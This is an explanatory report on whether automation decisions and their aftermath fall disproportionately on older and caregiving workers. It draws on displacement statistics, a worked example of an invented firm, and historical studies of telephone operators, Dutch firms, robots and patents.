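# Do automation decisions fall disproportionately on older and caregiving workers?

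## What does it mean for automation to fall disproportionately on a group?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers did before. It can raise output and create new kinds of work, but it can also eliminate jobs, so it harms some people more than others. Much of the debate over fairness concerns two overlapping groups, older workers and caregiving workers. In this report, older workers are those aged 40 or over, the group protected by US age discrimination law, unless the text gives another limit. Caregiving workers are employees who also look after a child or an ill, disabled or elderly relative. An employer may automate without either group in mind and still eliminate a larger share of their jobs than of other workers' jobs. It may also eliminate the same share of jobs in every group, but older and caregiving workers may then have the most difficulty finding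 new ones.

### Three ways of bearing a loss

Automation can harm workers by preventing jobs from opening, ending existing jobs, or leaving some people with a larger loss of income than others after their jobs end. Each harm is measured with different data, and a group can do badly on one measure and well on another.

Hiring losses are the hardest to see, because no employer records the people it would have hired. Researchers infer them from hiring rates, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using monthly payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen behind in the occupations where artificial intelligence (AI) could do the most, and the gap had opened through hiring. Separations, meaning any end of a job by layoff, resignation or retirement, also became rarer for young workers in those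 occupations. If employers had been dismissing unusually many of them, the separation rate would have risen.

Displacement is narrower than separation because it covers only jobs that end because the employer cut them, for reasons unrelated to the worker's conduct. In *Worker Displacement*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counts people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. By that count, 7.4 million people were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025. None of these reasons is specific to technology. A clerk whose work passes to software would probably report an abolished position, but so would a clerk whose manager merged two offices, and the official figures don't distinguish between them. The figures also don't settle how to classify a 60-year-old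 who takes a retirement package from a shrinking department and thinks of it as retiring.

Older workers are less likely to find work again after losing a job. Among displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 had work again in January 2026, against 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those aged 65 and over. Some of those without work had chosen to retire, so the gap somewhat overstates hardship. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the Great Recession in which job losers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44. Of the long-tenured workers who had lost full-time jobs and were back in full-time work, only about 49% earned as much as before. All these figures cover every kind of displacement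 and don't separate out workers replaced by automation.

### Two decisions, and a worked example

An employer first decides which jobs to automate. If that leaves it with more workers than it needs, it then decides whom to dismiss. Either decision alone can fall disproportionately on one group.

Suppose a firm has 100 claims processors, 60 of them aged 40 or over, and 100 sales staff, 30 of them aged 40 or over. It buys software that removes 50 processing jobs, and it dismisses processors from each age group in proportion to its size, so 30 older and 20 younger people go. Within the claims unit the cut is even, at half of each age group. Across the firm, a third of the 90 older workers lose their jobs, compared with fewer than a fifth of the 110 younger ones, because older workers were more likely to be processing claims.

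Now suppose the firm picks the best-paid processors, and 45 of the 50 turn out to be 40 or over. Half of its older workers lose their jobs, compared with fewer than one in twenty of its younger workers.

| What the firm does | Older workers dismissed (of 90) | Younger workers dismissed (of 110) | Rates inside the affected unit, older and younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automates claims, cuts in proportion | 30 (33%) | 20 (18%) | 50% and 50% |
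| Automates claims, cuts the best paid | 45 (50%) | 5 (4.5%) | 75% and 12.5% |
| Automates sales, cuts in proportion | 15 (17%) | 35 (32%) | 50% and 50% |
| Automates claims, stops replacing leavers | 0 | 0 | 0% and 0% |

Cutting 50 jobs with no age pattern would remove a quarter of each age group, including 22 or 23 older workers. Automating claims processing raises the number of older workers cut to 30, and choosing people by pay raises it to 45. In this case, the second decision added about twice as many older workers to the cuts as the first. If the firm had automated sales instead, younger staff would have lost jobs at the higher rate.

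In the last row, the firm dismisses nobody and lets the claims unit shrink as people leave. The loss falls on applicants, who are mostly young, because fifty vacancies never appear. As a rough indication of their age, 70% of workers aged 16 to 19 had been with their employer for a year or less, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024* (2024). But a 58-year-old whom another firm has just displaced is also an applicant, so hiring freezes that spare older employees also close the openings that older job losers need.

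The gap left by dismissals widens when older workers are less likely than younger ones to find new work. If, for simplicity, the 30 older people dismissed in the proportional cut are all between 55 and 64, the 20 younger ones are all between 25 and 54, and both groups find work at the national rates above, about 13 of the older group and 5 of the younger would still be without a job at the time of the survey. That is 14% of the firm's older workers and 5% of its younger ones. Older workers were 1.8 times as likely as younger ones to be dismissed, and nearly three times as likely to be dismissed and still be without a job then.

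The size of the disparity therefore depends on the comparison group, and US law already requires some employers to pick one. Guidance on severance agreements from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, notes that employers must provide extra information with waivers of age claims. According to the law firm Littler, an employer that wants such waivers from a group must give the workers 45 days to consider the offer and must disclose the job titles and ages of those it selected and those it did not. The disclosure covers the "decisional unit", which FindLaw's *EEOC Issues Regulations on Releases/Waivers of Age Discrimination Claims* describes as the group from which the employer made its choice. The same rule applies to voluntary exit packages offered to a group. If the invented firm treats its claims department as the unit, the disclosure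 after a proportional cut will show 50% and 50%, but not the firm's choice to automate claims and leave sales alone.

Lawyers instead divide discrimination claims by intent. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats a person worse because of a protected trait such as age. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others and lacks the justification the law requires. A worker can establish it "without proof of discriminatory intent", according to the Congressional Research Service. The firm that ranked its processors by pay used a neutral rule, so its older workers would most naturally claim disparate impact, unless they could show that the firm used pay as a pretext for age discrimination.

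### Exposure is not job loss

Much of what economists have written about AI and particular groups of workers concerns exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, trace most of the policy debate to one set of scores, which Eloundou and colleagues calculated in 2023 for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Human raters and the model GPT-4 took the tasks listed for each occupation in a US Department of Labor database and judged whether such a tool would cut the time needed for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. Eloundou and colleagues combined these judgments into a score for each occupation, and estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% had at least half.

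The invented firm shows why an exposure score does not tell us how many people will be dismissed. If a claims processor has ten tasks of equal length and software halves the time for six of them, exposure is 60% but the time saved is 30%, so 70 processors could do the work of 100. The firm might dismiss 30 people. It might instead cut its prices and handle more claims with all its staff, or do nothing for two years because the software does not fit its records. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending among other things on how strongly demand for the output responds. In their payroll sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% across the whole sample.

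Exposure scores are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 rubric, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. They call exposure scores "signals, not forecasts". What a tool could do also differs from what people use it for. *The Jagged Global Economy*, a 2026 study of exposure across countries, defines exposure as the working time that current technology could save, and lists the gap between theorised and observed exposure among the main criticisms of the concept. According to a review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on actual use. The review also warns against taking employers' accounts at face value, since a chief executive may find it more comfortable to blame AI for a layoff than to admit hiring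 too many people after the pandemic.

Exposure scores are also of limited use for questions about age or caregiving because each score applies to a whole occupation. A 25-year-old claims processor has the same score as a 61-year-old one. When researchers report that a group is highly exposed, they mean that its members tend to hold jobs with high scores. This is relevant to which jobs an employer might automate, but it doesn't show which workers the employer would then keep, or workers' adaptive capacity, which is how well they could manage a job change afterwards.

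### Why age is easy to measure and caregiving is not

Employers have their workers' ages in payroll files, and the disclosure rule for group layoffs requires employers to disclose them. The government's displacement survey also reports results by age, sex and race. But nobody has a routine reason to record that an employee cares for a parent, and the Bureau's summary of its 2026 displacement survey has no figures by caring role.

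Few national surveys identify carers, and *Family Caregiving Counts* (Caldwell, Bixby and colleagues, 2025) shows that those few are incomplete. One covers only people aged 50 and over, another covers only people who look after Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 and over, and a third asks about caregiving only in states that opt in. Estimates of the number of carers also depend on the definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 38.2 million people who give unpaid care to someone aged 65 or over with a condition related to ageing. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, counts 59 million carers of adults in the John A. Hartford Foundation's *AARP Report*. *Family Caregiving Counts* uses a figure of 63 million, which includes carers of disabled people of all ages.

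Small samples are another obstacle, which the National Academies' *Data Infrastructure for Measuring the Care Economy* lists alongside inconsistent definitions. The eldercare count rests on about 16,000 interviews, which found some 2,500 carers, of whom roughly 1,500 would have had jobs. If they were displaced at the national rate, about 70 would have lost a job in the past three years, too few to draw any conclusions about software.

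Researchers use sex, or the presence of a child at home, to stand in for caregiving. Both measures misclassify some caregivers as non-caregivers and some non-caregivers as caregivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population* reports 26.0 million employed fathers and 24.4 million employed mothers with a child under 18 at home in 2025. Comparing women with men therefore places more than half of working parents in the "non-caring" group. It also counts all 76.9 million employed women as caregivers, although 52.6 million of them had no child under 18 at home. Sex still has some value as a stand-in because many fathers do less of the daily care than mothers do, but these counts don't measure the difference.

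Parenthood is a better measure of childcare but nearly useless as a measure of other care. The main US labour survey defines parents as people living with their own children under 18 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment Characteristics of Families*, 2026). This excludes a grandmother raising her grandson and a divorced father whose daughter lives with her mother during the week. It also misses most people who look after their own parents. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unpaid Eldercare in the United States* (2025), 80% of eldercare providers have no child under 18 at home, and 79% care only for someone who lives elsewhere, so a list of household members would not identify them either.

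Older workers and caregiving workers also overlap through eldercare. People aged 55 to 64 are the most likely to provide it, at 24%, and 72% of all providers are 45 or over. A layoff that falls on older staff will probably affect many carers, whether or not caregiving influenced the decision.

Sex is a particularly weak guide to whether automation falls disproportionately on carers. Among employed people, 15% of women and 12% of men give eldercare, and men make up 11.2 million of the 23.6 million who do. If employers laid off 20% of these carers and 10% of everybody else, they would lay off 11.5% of women and 11.2% of men. A study with data on sex alone would find almost no difference, even though carers were twice as likely to be laid off. Such a study could just as easily make the opposite mistake and infer that employers treat carers differently when they don't. If software replaces clerical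 staff, who are mostly women, women's jobs will disappear faster than men's even if employers treat carers the same as their colleagues.

A survey that asks directly whether people provide care would also need to ask how much. The eldercare figures include anyone who helped more than once in the previous three or four months, but only a quarter of providers give care daily. Presumably these daily caregivers and parents of small children are the ones whose hours and absences a manager notices when drawing up a list. Better data will take time. The US health interview survey added a single question on caregiving in 2025, and adding one to the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of households, can take up to five years.

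## Did older workers lose more when their jobs were automated?

Census forms and government records usually give a person's age, so economists can follow workers of different ages through a technological change, which they can rarely do for carers. The most informative studies start from a known event, such as the day a telephone exchange went automatic or the year a firm spent unusually heavily on automation. They compare incumbent workers, meaning people who already held a job in the affected occupation or firm when the technology arrived, with similar people whose jobs it had not yet reached. The age cutoff between younger and older workers varies by study, from 26 to 55.

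### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

In 1920 operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were women, most of them young, and AT&T, the main telephone company, was the country's largest employer. With mechanical switching, customers turned a rotary dial, which moved equipment at the exchange to complete the circuit. AT&T expected the machines to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%.

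AT&T's regional companies switched from operators to machines one exchange at a time. Each switch, known as a cutover, took a few minutes after two or three years of preparation, and in smaller cities it usually converted every customer at once. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) dated the cutovers using AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had a cutover by 1940. Bigger cities tended to switch sooner, but the timing also depended a good deal on chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Lowell's operators therefore give some idea of what would have happened to those in Lawrence without the machines.

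Finding the same women ten years later was harder. Most women changed their surname when they married, so searching the 1930 census for a 1920 operator by name would miss many of them. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach historical records to relatives in their family trees. If a descendant had attached both census entries to the same woman, the researchers could link them. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, about 17% of the operators they were looking for. Women whose descendants use the site are not a random sample, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women the method tended to miss.

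They then matched operators with other working women from the same neighbourhood who were within five years of them in age and shared their race, marital status and other characteristics. They measured the gap between how operators and their matched neighbours fared in cities that switched, and subtracted the same gap in cities that did not. This removes the effects of local business conditions, which also affected the neighbours, and of operators' ordinary tendency to quit.

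The table gives the effect of a cutover on operators ten years later, in percentage points. Where there are two figures, they come from calculations with different controls.

| Age while an operator | Still a telephone operator | In any paid work | In a lower-paying occupation, among those working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | −5.0 | −2.8 to −4.1 | +6.2 to +7.4 |
| 21 to 25 | −7.4 to −8.3 | −2.6 to −3.2 | +12.5 to +18.6 |
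| 26 and over | −12.0 to −13.9 | −6.6 to −7.5 | +6.1 to +9.0 |

Operators aged 26 and over lost the most switchboard jobs, partly because they were the most likely to have stayed in those jobs otherwise. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, according to AT&T memos, and many of the younger women would have left well before the end of the decade. About half of the older women who lost switchboard jobs, or slightly more, ended up with no job. The effect on employment was smaller for the younger groups, and three of the four estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

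The gap between the age groups is 2.5 to 4.7 points, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could produce a gap of that size. There is strong evidence that older operators lost work because of cutovers, but only suggestive evidence that they lost more than younger operators did.

The last column shows a different pattern. Operators who were still working a decade later had often moved to lower-paying occupations, but the older women had not fallen further than the rest, and women who had been 21 to 25 had fallen the most. Some of this may be selection, because older women who could find only poor jobs may have stopped working and so would not appear in that column.

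A census taken every ten years also doesn't show what happened in between. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities for a report published in 1933. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries, which leaves about a third with no new job. Many of those who found work had first been unemployed for a while, and then earned less than before.

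Young women who came of working age after a cutover did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched, which removed nearly 2% of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held there. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross find no fall in these women's employment rate. They estimate a change of 0.03 percentage points, give or take a little under one point. More of the women became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. The adjustment was harder in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

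The occupation also aged as it shrank. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and they wanted experienced ones. Young, white, American-born women were 68.5% of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 and 27.8% in 1940. Automation favoured the older operators who stayed, but many of the older women whose jobs were automated had stopped working, so the 1940 figures alone don't show how older operators fared overall.

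"Older" in this study means over 25. The women studied had a few years' experience in an occupation, at a time when many employers still expected women to leave when they married, so the study provides little direct evidence about workers in their late fifties.

### Dutch firms, 2000 to 2016

The operators worked in one industry and lost out to one machine, whereas *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) covers every kind of automation across the Dutch private sector, outside finance. Statistics Netherlands asks firms each year how much they pay outside suppliers for automation services, which include self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service.

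Some firms spend little on automation services in most years and then a lot at once. The researchers counted an automation event when a firm's spending on these services, as a share of its other costs, was at least three times the average share in its other years. Of 35,567 firms, 10,422 had at least one such event.

Firms that automate tend to grow faster than firms that do not, so comparing their workers would mix up the effect of the technology with the effect of working for a growing firm. The researchers therefore compared workers at a firm with an automation event only with workers at firms whose own event came at least five years later. All the workers had been with their firm for at least three years, and the researchers matched the two groups on industry, calendar year and previous pay. This left about 100,000 workers at automating firms and 918,000 in the comparison group.

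In the published version of a study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, the average incumbent worker at an automating firm lost wages equal to 9% of one year's earnings over five years. The figure was 10% in the 2020 draft and about 8% in an earlier draft, *Automatic Reaction*. Older workers lost more in all three versions.

According to the 2020 draft, the loss began at about 1% of annual pay in the year of the automation event and grew to 3% four years later. Daily pay hardly changed for people in work, so almost all of the loss came from days without a job. By the end of the period, 12.5% of workers at automating firms were leaving each year, against 8.8% in the comparison group. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost wages, in a country where people could then draw unemployment benefit for up to 38 months.

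These averages cover everyone who was there at the start, including the majority who stayed. The average worker spent about 13 extra days out of work over five years. Since most had no extra days, those who lost their jobs must have had far more than 13.

Workers aged 50 and over lost about 3.1% of a year's earnings in each of the five years, compared with 1.3% for people in their forties, 1.9% for those in their thirties and 2.1% for those under 30. Over the five years, that adds up to about 15% of a year's pay for the oldest group and 7% for people in their forties. Only the gap between those two groups passes even a lenient statistical test, and the estimate for the under-30s is too imprecise to be much use.

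The older workers lost more because they spent longer without work after leaving an automating firm. They were no more likely than the others to leave. Some of them had retired early. The chance of drawing a pension before the legal retirement age rose by 0.3 percentage points, from a base of 1.7%, and the increase came entirely from the oldest workers. The records don't show which of them were glad to retire and which had given up looking for work.

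Age is also hard to separate from time with the employer. *Automatic Reaction* reports that older workers and longer-serving workers, who are often the same people, each bore a disproportionate share of the loss. Workers who had joined the firm less than three years before the event had no detectable loss of income. A 55-year-old who had joined a year before the event might have lost less than a 40-year-old who had been there since school, though the published estimates don't test this.

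### Computers in the office

Bessen and colleagues ran the same analysis for spending on computers and found no loss for incumbent workers. However, most workplaces had computers well before 2000, and US data go back further.

In *How Did Computerization Since the 1980s Affect Older Workers?*, a brief from Boston College's Center for Retirement Research, Belbase and Chen (2019) used the government's household labour survey to track who held routine jobs between 1979 and 2017. Routine jobs consist largely of tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, bank telling or repetitive assembly, and were the easiest for computers and computer-controlled machines to take over. The share of workers aged 25 to 54 in routine jobs fell from 55.1% to 35.7%, while the share of those aged 55 to 64 fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. Both groups moved into professional and managerial work at about the same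 pace, and Belbase and Chen concluded that older workers had fared much like everyone else.

They suggest that older workers had caught up in the skills that mattered. In 1998, 49.0% of workers aged 55 to 64 used a computer, compared with 60.8% of younger workers. By 2012, the figures were 85.6% and 87.7%. The gap in college degrees also narrowed.

Older workers were at first slightly less likely than younger ones to hold routine jobs, but later became slightly more likely to. The share of older workers in routine jobs fell by 15.5 points, compared with 19.4 points for younger workers. Older workers may have kept their routine jobs while younger ones stopped entering them, or each new generation reaching 55 may have stayed in the occupations it already had.

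A larger problem is that the brief compares different people at different times. Those aged 55 to 64 in 2017 were between 17 and 26 in 1979. The shares also count only people in work. Suppose a bank loses 100 tellers to software, all aged 58, and every one of them retires. The share of older workers in routine jobs falls, much as it would if all 100 had become analysts. Belbase and Chen acknowledge in an endnote that their figures are cross-sectional and that studies following particular groups over time have found exceptions. Their evidence shows that computers didn't reach older workers' jobs more often than younger workers' jobs, but it can't show what happened to the people who lost those jobs.

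Péter Hudomiet and Robert Willis studied older US workers from 1984 to 2017, and the National Bureau of Economic Research summarises their findings in *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021). When computers came into a job, the annual retirement rate of older workers with limited computer skills was more than one percentage point higher. Some took pay cuts or moved to less demanding jobs. The difference began to disappear after 2000, which may partly explain why Dutch firms' computer purchases in the following years did so little harm.

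### Industrial robots

Robots affected a different age group. In *Demographics and Automation*, a 2018 working paper, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used US data to argue that industrial robots mainly replaced workers aged 36 to 55. Their explanation is that middle-aged workers do much of the manual production work, such as welding and assembly, that robots can take over. They also found that countries with faster-ageing populations adopted more robots, especially in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers. On this account, firms buy robots partly because middle-aged production workers are becoming scarce, so some of the jobs that robots fill would have been hard to fill anyway.

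Robots did little harm to people over 55, but they probably did harm "older workers" as a US court would use the term. About three quarters of the 36-to-55 band is over 40, and so protected by US age discrimination law.

Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues estimated in *German Robots* (2017) that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs in Germany between 1994 and 2014, and that new service jobs made up for the loss. But robots did not raise the risk of displacement for people already working in manufacturing. Workers in the industries with the most robots were more likely to stay with their original employer, often doing different tasks. Manufacturing employment fell because there were fewer openings for young people entering the labour market. In effect, German manufacturers cut jobs as people left, as the invented claims firm does in the last row of the previous section's table.

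So robots hurt middle-aged workers in one country and new entrants in another. Some of this difference comes from the studies' different methods. Still, it is hard to conclude from them that robots affect each age group the same way regardless of how firms choose to reduce their workforce.

### Ten years after losing a job to technology

In April 2026 Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, two economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, published a study that follows people for a decade after they lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026) describes it in the *Fortune* article *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*. Mei and Rindels used government surveys that have tracked more than 20,000 people, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another born in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations where technology had cut employment most. They then compared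 people displaced from those occupations with people displaced from others and with people who had not been displaced.

Over the ten years after the job loss, the real earnings of technology-displaced workers grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. This was mainly because they moved down the occupational ladder, into more routine work that required less analysis and less dealing with people. They also took about a month longer to find a job. If they lost their jobs during a recession, the gap in time unemployed between them and other displaced workers grew by about three weeks.

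Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other technology-displaced workers over the decade. Mei and Rindels attribute this to flexibility, since these workers changed occupations more readily and moved into jobs that used the new technology. According to KTVZ, an Oregon television station, workers with shorter tenure and those who retrained also did better, which fits the Dutch result for recent hires. Still, people displaced between 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

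There are reasons to be careful with the age finding. *Fortune* gives a single figure for three traits that tend to go together (youth, a degree and living in a city), so it is not clear how much of the advantage comes from each. The study also uses occupation to decide which job losses were due to technology, so a typist whose firm went bankrupt in 1991 would count as displaced by technology even if computers had nothing to do with it. Anyone in the group born in the 1980s with ten years of earnings after a job loss must have lost the job by about age 36, so the evidence on people displaced in their fifties comes only from the earlier group.

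### Reconciling the findings

The age of the workers whose jobs were automated has depended on the technology. Automatic switchboards replaced operators who were mostly women under 26. Robots took over the work of people between 36 and 55. Computers took over routine jobs, which workers aged 55 to 64 were about as likely to hold as anyone else. At Dutch firms that had just automated, workers over 50 were no more likely to leave than their younger colleagues.

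The losses that followed were more often unequal, and the gaps were fairly similar in size. Operators over 25 were about twice as likely as younger ones to be out of work because of a cutover. Dutch workers over 50 lost 1.5 to just over 2 times as much income as younger age groups. In the Goldman Sachs study, the more flexible workers lost about half as much as the rest. These studies measure different things, and the margins of error for the operators and the Dutch workers are wide enough to allow for a much smaller gap. But the gaps all run in the same direction, which is consistent with general displacement figures: people over 55 are less likely to be back in work after losing a job for any reason.

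The research is mixed. In a footnote to the working-paper version of *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross note that studies of workers in declining occupations broadly find larger losses among younger or lower-skilled people. Those studies follow occupations that shrink over many years rather than in a single event, and experienced workers may be well placed to keep their jobs during a slow decline. The kind of technology may matter too. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), who measure new technology from the text of patents, find that labour-saving inventions predict lower earnings for workers in general, while inventions that assist workers predict losses mainly for older or highly paid ones.

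Even when a technology mostly affects young people's jobs, the losses can fall heavily on a small group of older workers. White, American-born women made up nine in ten of the telephone industry's operators, and roughly a quarter of these women were over 25 in 1920. If the estimates in the table applied to all of them, that quarter accounted for about two fifths of the employment that operators lost to the dial.

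## Why can the same technology cost an experienced worker more?

People who have done a job for years are usually good at one way of doing it. When a new machine or program changes the job, some of that skill loses its value, while a recruit who never learned the old way has no such skill to lose. Economists call this skill obsolescence. It could make employers more likely to cut experienced workers, and it could make those workers' losses larger afterwards because they have less to offer the next employer. Other explanations, such as slow re-employment, apply only after a job has ended.

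### Matching patents to jobs

To test for skill obsolescence, researchers need to know when a technology reached a job and whether it took over the work or changed how people did it. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (*Technology and Labor Displacement*, 2023) worked out both from the text of US patents.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to pick out the routine, rule-following tasks in a US government dictionary that lists the tasks of each occupation. GPT-4 classed about 62% of tasks as routine. They treated the rest, including tasks that GPT-4 called mixed, as non-routine.

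Next the researchers identified breakthrough patents, the 10% with the highest scores. A patent scores highly if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. A program then converted the text of each patent and each set of tasks into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how close each patent was to each set of tasks. The researchers kept only the closest fifth of the pairings.

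The researchers call a breakthrough patent labour-saving for an occupation if it resembles the occupation's routine tasks, and labour-augmenting, meaning that it helps people do the work, if it resembles the non-routine ones. A patent for processing medical savings accounts most resembles the routine work of insurance claims clerks, while one for estimating construction costs most resembles the non-routine work of architects. The same patent can be both, as with the one for copying DNA, which is labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

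Each occupation gets two scores for each industry and year. The labour-saving score is

share of routine tasks × log(1 + total similarity to that industry's new breakthrough patents),

and the labour-augmenting score uses the non-routine share in the same way. Kogan and colleagues call these scores exposure. Unlike the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, they change from year to year as inventions arrive.

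As a check, Kogan and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a patented technology could do some of an occupation's tasks. It answered yes for 86% of the closest matches and 4% of the most distant ones. This is weak support, because the same model had sorted the tasks in the first place. Employment data are better evidence. Over ten years, a labour-saving score at the 90th percentile rather than the median was associated with 3.9% lower employment in that occupation and industry. The same difference in the labour-augmenting score was associated with 8.3% higher employment.

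The last step was to link the scores to people, using workers' occupations from a government survey and their yearly earnings from 1981 to 2016 from Social Security records. The records follow people between employers, so they include those who lost their jobs and earned nothing. The researchers compared workers who were the same age and had similar past earnings, either in the same occupation in different industries or in the same industry in different occupations.

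Firms may invent labour-saving machines when a group of workers has become unusually expensive, and that group's pay might have fallen even without the machines. Kogan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the patents that earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology would have predicted. The estimates were similar, though less precise.

### Losing out in a growing occupation

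The table shows the effect of moving from the median score to the 90th percentile. Earnings are the total over the next five years compared with the worker's previous average. The records don't show whether a worker resigned or was dismissed, so job loss means leaving the employer within five years and having earnings growth in the bottom fifth.

| Age | Earnings, labour-saving | Earnings, labour-augmenting | Job loss, labour-saving | Job loss, labour-augmenting |
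|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 35 | −2.2% | 0.0% | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 35 to 45 | −1.5% | −1.7% | +0.8 points | +0.9 points |
| 45 to 55 | −2.8% | −1.8% | +1.5 points | +1.0 points |

Labour-saving technology hurt incumbent workers of every age. On average, it cut their earnings by 2.1% and raised their risk of job loss by 1.1 percentage points from a baseline of almost 18%. Those who lost a job in this sense earned about 60% less over the five years, so the extra job losses account for roughly half of the average fall in earnings.

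Kogan and colleagues describe the loss from labour-saving technology as essentially unrelated to age, although they estimate that the oldest group lost 0.6 points more than the youngest in the main analysis and 1.1 points more in the version with predicted patents. The larger gap would rarely arise by chance.

Labour-augmenting technology had almost no effect on the earnings of workers under 35, but it cost those over 35 nearly 2%. People who moved into the affected jobs earned about 4% more than similar incumbents had earned before. Employment in the occupation grew and its average pay hardly changed, so occupation-level figures would not have shown the older workers' losses.

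Earnings losses differ more by pay than by age. Among workers in the same occupation and industry, labour-augmenting technology reduced the earnings of those in the bottom half of the pay scale by about 0.9%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The best-paid 5% lost 4.6%. Their risk of job loss rose by 3.8 percentage points, which accounts for about three quarters of their fall in earnings.

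The main limitation of these results for the question of older workers is that the sample excludes anyone over 55. In the version with predicted patents, the average effect of labour-augmenting technology is also no longer distinguishable from zero, though the gaps between age groups and pay groups remain. The estimate for newcomers comes from a small sample of people who chose to move, presumably because they expected to do well. Patent dates are only a rough guide to when employers started using an invention.

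Workers' earnings also grew by about 2.5% over five years when their industry as a whole produced many more inventions (one standard deviation more), not counting the direct effect on workers whose own tasks resembled the inventions.

### How a helpful tool can lower someone's pay

Kogan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which cheaper technology has two opposing effects on pay for a task. Employers use more technology and less labour for each unit of work, but the work also costs less, so they want more of it done. Pay for the task falls if the first effect is stronger.

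They estimate that if a task becomes 1% cheaper, employers want about 1.2% more of it. If a machine becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, employers raise the ratio of machines to labour by about 1.7% for routine tasks and about 0.9% for non-routine ones. The routine figure is above 1.2%, so labour-saving technology lowers pay, while the non-routine figure is below it, so labour-augmenting technology raises the value of each unit of a worker's skill.

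The model then assumes that a new labour-augmenting tool makes some of each incumbent's skill obsolete. The tool also has a small chance of resetting a worker's skill to a random level, which would probably lower it for a very skilled worker and raise it for a beginner.

When a tool's price falls by 63% (one unit on the model's logarithmic scale), the published parameters imply that pay in an entirely routine job falls by about 3.1% for everyone, whatever their skill. In an entirely non-routine job, the value of skill rises by about 3.1%. A recruit who trained on the new tool gets all of that gain, but a typical incumbent loses 4% of her skill and ends up 0.9% worse off. An incumbent with twice the typical skill expects to end up 1.6% worse off, while one with half the typical skill roughly breaks even. These figures leave out the gains from a more productive industry.

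The researchers chose the model's parameters to fit their own estimates, so the fit isn't independent evidence that skill loss is the cause. The model also underpredicts the largest losses, giving 3.0% for the best-paid 5% of workers, against 4.6% in the data. Something besides lost skill may be contributing to their losses.

### Pay that rises with length of service

One possible reason is that many firms pay people more the longer they stay, sometimes raising their pay by more than their output has grown. The economist Edward Lazear argued in 1979 that the promise of higher pay later gives workers a reason to work hard and stay. Long-serving staff also learn skills that are useful only at that firm, and employers often share the benefit with them through higher pay.

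Suppose an insurer pays a claims adjuster with 25 years' service $90,000 a year. She produces $100,000 of work, $20,000 of which depends on knowing the firm's old records system. A recruit costs $60,000 and produces $65,000. If the firm replaces the records system, the adjuster produces only $80,000, so the firm loses $10,000 a year by keeping her on the same pay, while it still makes $5,000 on the recruit. If it dismisses her, she would probably earn $80,000 at most elsewhere, because other insurers have no reason to pay for knowledge of a system they never used. Like skill obsolescence, this mechanism predicts that experienced workers will lose their jobs more often and lose more earnings when they do.

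In US records, the extra risk of job loss that came with labour-saving technology was 1.4 points for the lowest-paid quarter of an occupation and 0.9 for the best-paid 5%. If saving on high wages were the main force, the best-paid workers should have faced the greater risk. So the invented firm that used its new claims software to dismiss its best-paid processors doesn't look typical of American employers in those years.

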